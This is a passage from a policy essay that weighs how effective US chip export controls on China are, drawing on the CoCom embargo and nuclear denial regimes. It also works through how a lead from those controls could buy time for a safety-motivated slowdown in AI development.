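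AI may yet cross a larger threshold, superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people. Horowitz and Kahn concede that it could give its creator a lasting advantage, though they call the idea ambiguous and unproven. If they are wrong to doubt it, a two-month lead at the right moment could be worth more than a two-year lead today. Much of the disagreement over the chip controls comes from different views of how likely such an advantage is.

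### CoCom, the embargo on the Soviet bloc

From 1949 to 1994, the United States, most of its NATO allies and Japan used the Coordinating Committee for Multilateral Export Controls (CoCom) to restrict sales of computers, machine tools and other strategic technology to the Soviet bloc. CoCom is a good check on the comparison between chips and centrifuges because its main target was a large industrial power and the technology it controlled kept improving.

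There is no sound estimate of the delay from controls on electronics either. Maurice Mountain, who directed the Defense Department's export control work, estimated in 1978 that these controls had contributed to an American lead of two to five years over the Soviet Union. Controls were only one cause of that lead, and Mountain, like Williamson, was judging his own office's work. The department later calculated from leaked KGB documents that Soviet buying and theft had cut the American lead in microelectronics from 10–12 years in the mid-1970s to 4–6 years in the mid-1980s. Mountain's estimate is hard to reconcile with those figures, so the officials were probably measuring different things.

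At the midpoint of each range, Soviet microelectronics had reached the American level of 1964 by 1975, and the American level of 1980 by 1985. The Soviet Union had covered 16 years of American progress in 10 years, with the embargo in force throughout. The Defense Department had a reason to exaggerate the theft because it wanted stricter controls, but even half of that gain would count against the embargo.

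The Soviet Union still didn't catch up. Galeev and Sastry conclude that CoCom worked "for all intents and purposes", despite constant leaks. *Hard Then, Harder Now* attributes the lag more to the Soviet economy, where managers had reason to avoid new technology because adopting it could make them miss their quotas. Galeev and Sastry's own evidence supports the economic explanation. They describe how a truck factory, arms plants, the state tourist agency and the Soviet Olympic Committee would all pursue the same IBM computer, often outbidding one another.

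The embargo and the poor use of imported machines probably both mattered, and each made the other worse, as export controls and bad management did in nuclear programmes. An economy that wasted imported machines needed more of them, so the embargo hurt it more. China wastes some of its chips too, since companies and local governments have hoarded them, but its AI firms compete for customers and so are under pressure not to waste many. CoCom's results therefore probably overstate how well the controls on China will work.

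The Soviet Union lagged by four to six years in microelectronics, close to SMIC's lag of about five years at 7 nm. Yet China's AI models trail American ones by only months, because Chinese developers could buy, smuggle and rent foreign chips and learn from American models. The Soviet army had no such easy way to make up for its poor electronics.

*Hard Then, Harder Now* goes further and suggests that the controls may be improving China's technology. Its evidence includes Huawei's 7 nm phone and DeepSeek's R1. This is weak support, since SMIC shipped its first 7 nm chips before the broad controls of 2022 and DeepSeek trained on Nvidia hardware. The study is more persuasive about alliances:

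- CoCom's members belonged to military alliances against the Soviet Union. The Netherlands and Germany face no direct threat from China, and South Korea and Taiwan worry about provoking it.
- Trade with the Soviet bloc was at most 10 per cent of the members' total. China is the largest trading partner of Germany, Japan, South Korea and Taiwan.
- CoCom's decisions bound all its members at once. Washington now negotiates with each government separately, and Chinese firms have used the gaps between announcements to stockpile chips and DUV machines.

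Even CoCom's better conditions didn't prevent serious breaches. In the early 1980s, Toshiba Machine of Japan and Kongsberg of Norway sold the Soviet Union milling machines that helped it make quieter submarine propellers. Toshiba had previously refused, but agreed after learning that French firms were selling similar equipment. According to the Takshashila Institution, the nine machines cost about $17 million, and the Defense Department put the cost of offsetting their effects at $30 billion. Leaked production equipment can do lasting harm, which is a reason to worry more about lithography machines than about any one shipment of chips.

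### Control of supply and allied cooperation

The Takshashila Institution judges a denial regime by how much of the supply chain the imposing country controls and how much cooperation it can sustain from other countries. It calls a regime that is strong in both an "Iron Gate" and one that is weak in both a "Hollow Threat", such as the American attempt to restrict strong encryption in the 1990s, which failed because any competent programmer could write the software. The ratings below are rough judgements.

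| Goods denied | Control of supply | Cooperation | What the target obtained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Centrifuge parts for Pakistan, 1978–81 | Moderate | Patchy | Enough for a working plant |
| Computers and machine tools for the Soviet bloc, 1949–94 | High | Good in the 1960s, weaker later | A great deal, much of it by spying |
| EUV machines for China, since 2019 | Complete | High | Only parts |
| Immersion DUV machines for China | High until 2026 | Late and partial | Enough for 7 nm production |
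| AI chips for China, since 2022 | High | Uneven | Hundreds of thousands, legally and by smuggling |

The two lithography rows show why cooperation between governments matters. ASML leads in both kinds of machine, but its lead was of little use for export controls until the Dutch government acted, which it did in time only for EUV.

The Nuclear Suppliers Group agreed its list of dual-use goods too late to affect Pakistan's first bomb or Iraq's purchases in the 1980s. The record therefore doesn't support the institution's own example of an Iron Gate, which is the group's barrier around uranium enrichment after India's 1974 test. The ban on EUV machines fits the description far better than anything the nuclear suppliers did in those years.

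The test also has to be combined with an assessment of the target's own abilities, which the institution covers in a separate framework. It cites India, which lost access to foreign rocket technology and then developed cheap satellite launches. China has more engineers and money than India, so a control that would have delayed India for decades might delay China for much less time.

### What the time is for

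Supporters of nuclear controls wanted time for diplomacy, or for the target country's government to change its mind. Supporters of chip controls disagree about what the time is for. Anthropic's *Two scenarios for the US and China in 2028* says that democracies must lead in AI so that they can shape its rules, and credits their advantage in compute to innovation and export controls. For people who mainly want a military or political lead, the time is useful only if the leader keeps advancing.

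Others want to use the lead to slow down. Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, argues in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that "an extra year or two" before models reach critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the risk of something going seriously wrong, if developers used it to make AI safer. He thinks a slowdown in 2023 would have achieved little, because models were then too weak for researchers to learn much from them about the dangers of later ones.

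The Anthropic co-founder's year or two of delay would come from slowing American companies. According to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development*, he says that a slowdown must not let China overtake, and he supports restrictions on chips and chipmaking equipment. The restrictions are meant to prevent China from overtaking while American companies slow down. Anthropic competes with Chinese developers, so it would also gain commercially from them.

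Some arithmetic shows how the two fit together. Let the American lead be $L$ months. Suppose American developers slow to a fraction $s$ of their former speed while Chinese developers continue at a fraction $c$ of that speed. After $t$ months the lead, measured in months of progress at the old speed, is

$$L - (c-s)\,t$$

and the slowdown has gained $(1-s)\,t$ months. To gain a year, the Americans could go at half speed for two years. If the lead starts at 7 months and China keeps up the full former speed, China finishes 5 months ahead. If China manages only three-quarters of that speed, the Americans keep a lead of 1 month.

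The chip controls can't provide Amodei's extra year, but they might determine whether the United States could take it without losing its lead. If the controls account for one to five months of that lead, it would have started at two to six months without them. In the slower Chinese case, the United States would then have ended the two years somewhere between level with China and four months behind.

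There is reason to think Chinese progress would slow down as well. ChinaTalk estimates that China is 6 to 7 months behind but would be 13 to 14 months behind if it couldn't follow American developers by training on their models' outputs, hiring the same data suppliers later at lower prices, or picking up their ideas. The analysis starts from an Institute for Progress estimate that the leading American developers have about 16 times as much compute as the Chinese ones, which should produce a lead of about 13 months. The simple formula for turning compute into time gives nearly the same answer, $\ln 16/\ln 15 \approx 1.02$ years, or 12 months. How much Chinese progress would slow depends on how much copying helps, and there is little evidence on that.

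If the estimate is right, American developers could even hold finished models back for six months without losing much of their lead, because Chinese developers would have nothing new to copy in the meantime. Parrack (2026), in *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?*, also thinks the US could probably slow down without giving up too much of its lead. He puts the American advantage in compute at nine to one and expects it to matter more as AI does more of the research. Both arguments depend on the chip controls remaining effective for as long as the slowdown lasts.

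Many in Washington draw the opposite conclusion from a short lead. 80,000 Hours reports that David Sacks, formerly Trump's AI adviser, said the United States was only six to nine months ahead and so "every month counts". Trump says that "whoever wins AI wins" (Kumari 2026, *AI slow down*).

So far the developers have used little of the lead. According to Parekh (2026) in *AI*, Anthropic delayed the initial training of its next model by at least six weeks in November 2026 and adopted a 14-day wait before using a new model to improve the next one. Six weeks is about a fifth of a seven-month lead, and the United States loses less than that if other American companies don't pause.

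The United States could also use the time to seek an agreement with China, which would be the closest parallel to the nuclear case. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Amodei wants talks with China on AI safety while the United States keeps its export controls. Salib (2026), in *How to Make an AI Deal With China*, argues that China will never accept a deal that keeps it permanently in second place, and that Washington should threaten tighter trade restrictions to get a mutual one. Nuclear suppliers could reward restraint by selling reactors to states that accepted inspections. An equivalent offer to China would probably have to include chips, and Washington has already traded access to some of those for other concessions. In August 2025 it allowed sales of Nvidia's H20 again, reportedly in exchange for easier access to Chinese minerals.
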